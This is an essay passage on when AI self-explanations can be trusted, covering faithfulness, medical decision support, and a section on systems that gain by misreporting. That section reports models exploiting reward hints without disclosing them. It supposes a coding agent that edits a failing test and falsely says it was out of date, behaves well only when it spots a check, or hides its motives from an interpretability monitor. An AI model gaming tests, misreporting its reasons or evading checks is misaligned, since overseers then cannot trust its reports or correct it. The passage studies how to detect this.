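Herrewijnen and colleagues describe three ways to use models for explanation. A model can put the results of other explanation methods into plain language, it can give arguments for a person to weigh, and several models can offer different points of view. In medicine, a model might present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. They suggest testing whether the explanations help by comparing people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without them.

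An explanation must be faithful when the action depends on how the system reached its decision, as it does for an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would change the result. Faithfulness matters less when the user can check the explanation against other evidence. If a model points out that a patient's rash fits measles, the doctor can examine the rash and judge the argument on that evidence, however the model arrived at it. Some researchers argue that actionability complements faithfulness and can't replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but that claim is too strong for this medical example, which is their own.

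Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that self-explanations are not enough when a system makes high-stakes decisions with no human involved to weigh the arguments before it acts. In these cases, they call for monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

### When a system gains by misreporting

A self-report is hardest to trust when the system benefits from a false one. Zerilli and colleagues considered the objection that people, unlike machines, risk dismissal or disgrace if they misbehave. They replied that machines don't need such incentives because they "cannot be incentivised to behave poorly". That may have been true of a program that scores loan applications, but developers now train language models by rewarding outputs that people or automated graders approve of. When Anthropic rewarded models for giving wrong answers that hints pointed to, the models learned to exploit the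 hints almost every time and rarely mentioned them.

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. It can't fix the program, so it edits the failing test and explains, "The test was out of date." The user may be content if that was the agent's reason, but has a serious problem if the agent edited the test only because passing would count as success.

The user can first check whether the test was out of date. If it was not, the agent was at best mistaken. If it was, the agent might still have edited the test for the other reason. The user could run the task again with a test that is clearly up to date. If the agent edits that one too and gives the same explanation, the original explanation becomes doubtful. But an agent that recognised the second run as a check might leave the test alone even if its original explanation was false.

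Researchers could then look inside the model for activations that represented the test as out of date before the agent edited it, suppress them, and see whether the agent still made the edit. They could do the same with activations that represented passing as a success. If only the second suppression stopped the edit, that would be strong evidence against the agent's explanation. The result of suppressing just one set would be harder to interpret if both considerations were present and either was enough to cause the edit.

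The agent's explanation doesn't mention activations, but researchers can still check it, just as police can check a witness's statement against phone records even if the witness doesn't know how a phone network works. Demanding a mechanism report from the agent would not help much, because an agent with a motive to lie about its reasons would have the same motive to lie about its activations. The researchers would then have a longer statement to check by the same methods.

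Those methods are still unreliable. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder sometimes invents details, and auditors who used it without access to the training data usually failed to find a hidden motive. Even a much better check would leave some doubt. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 explanations are false, and a check flags 12 of them along with 49 of the 980 true ones. Only about one flag in five is correct. Of the 939 explanations it doesn't flag, 8 are false, so the share of false ones falls from 2 percent to just under 1 percent. This would help an overseer decide which explanations to investigate, but it wouldn't justify leaving the agent in charge of a hospital's software.

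A check can also lose its value if developers reward the model for passing it. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to represent its motives in a form that the check doesn't detect, and its score would improve either way. To tell which happened, developers need at least one other check kept out of training.
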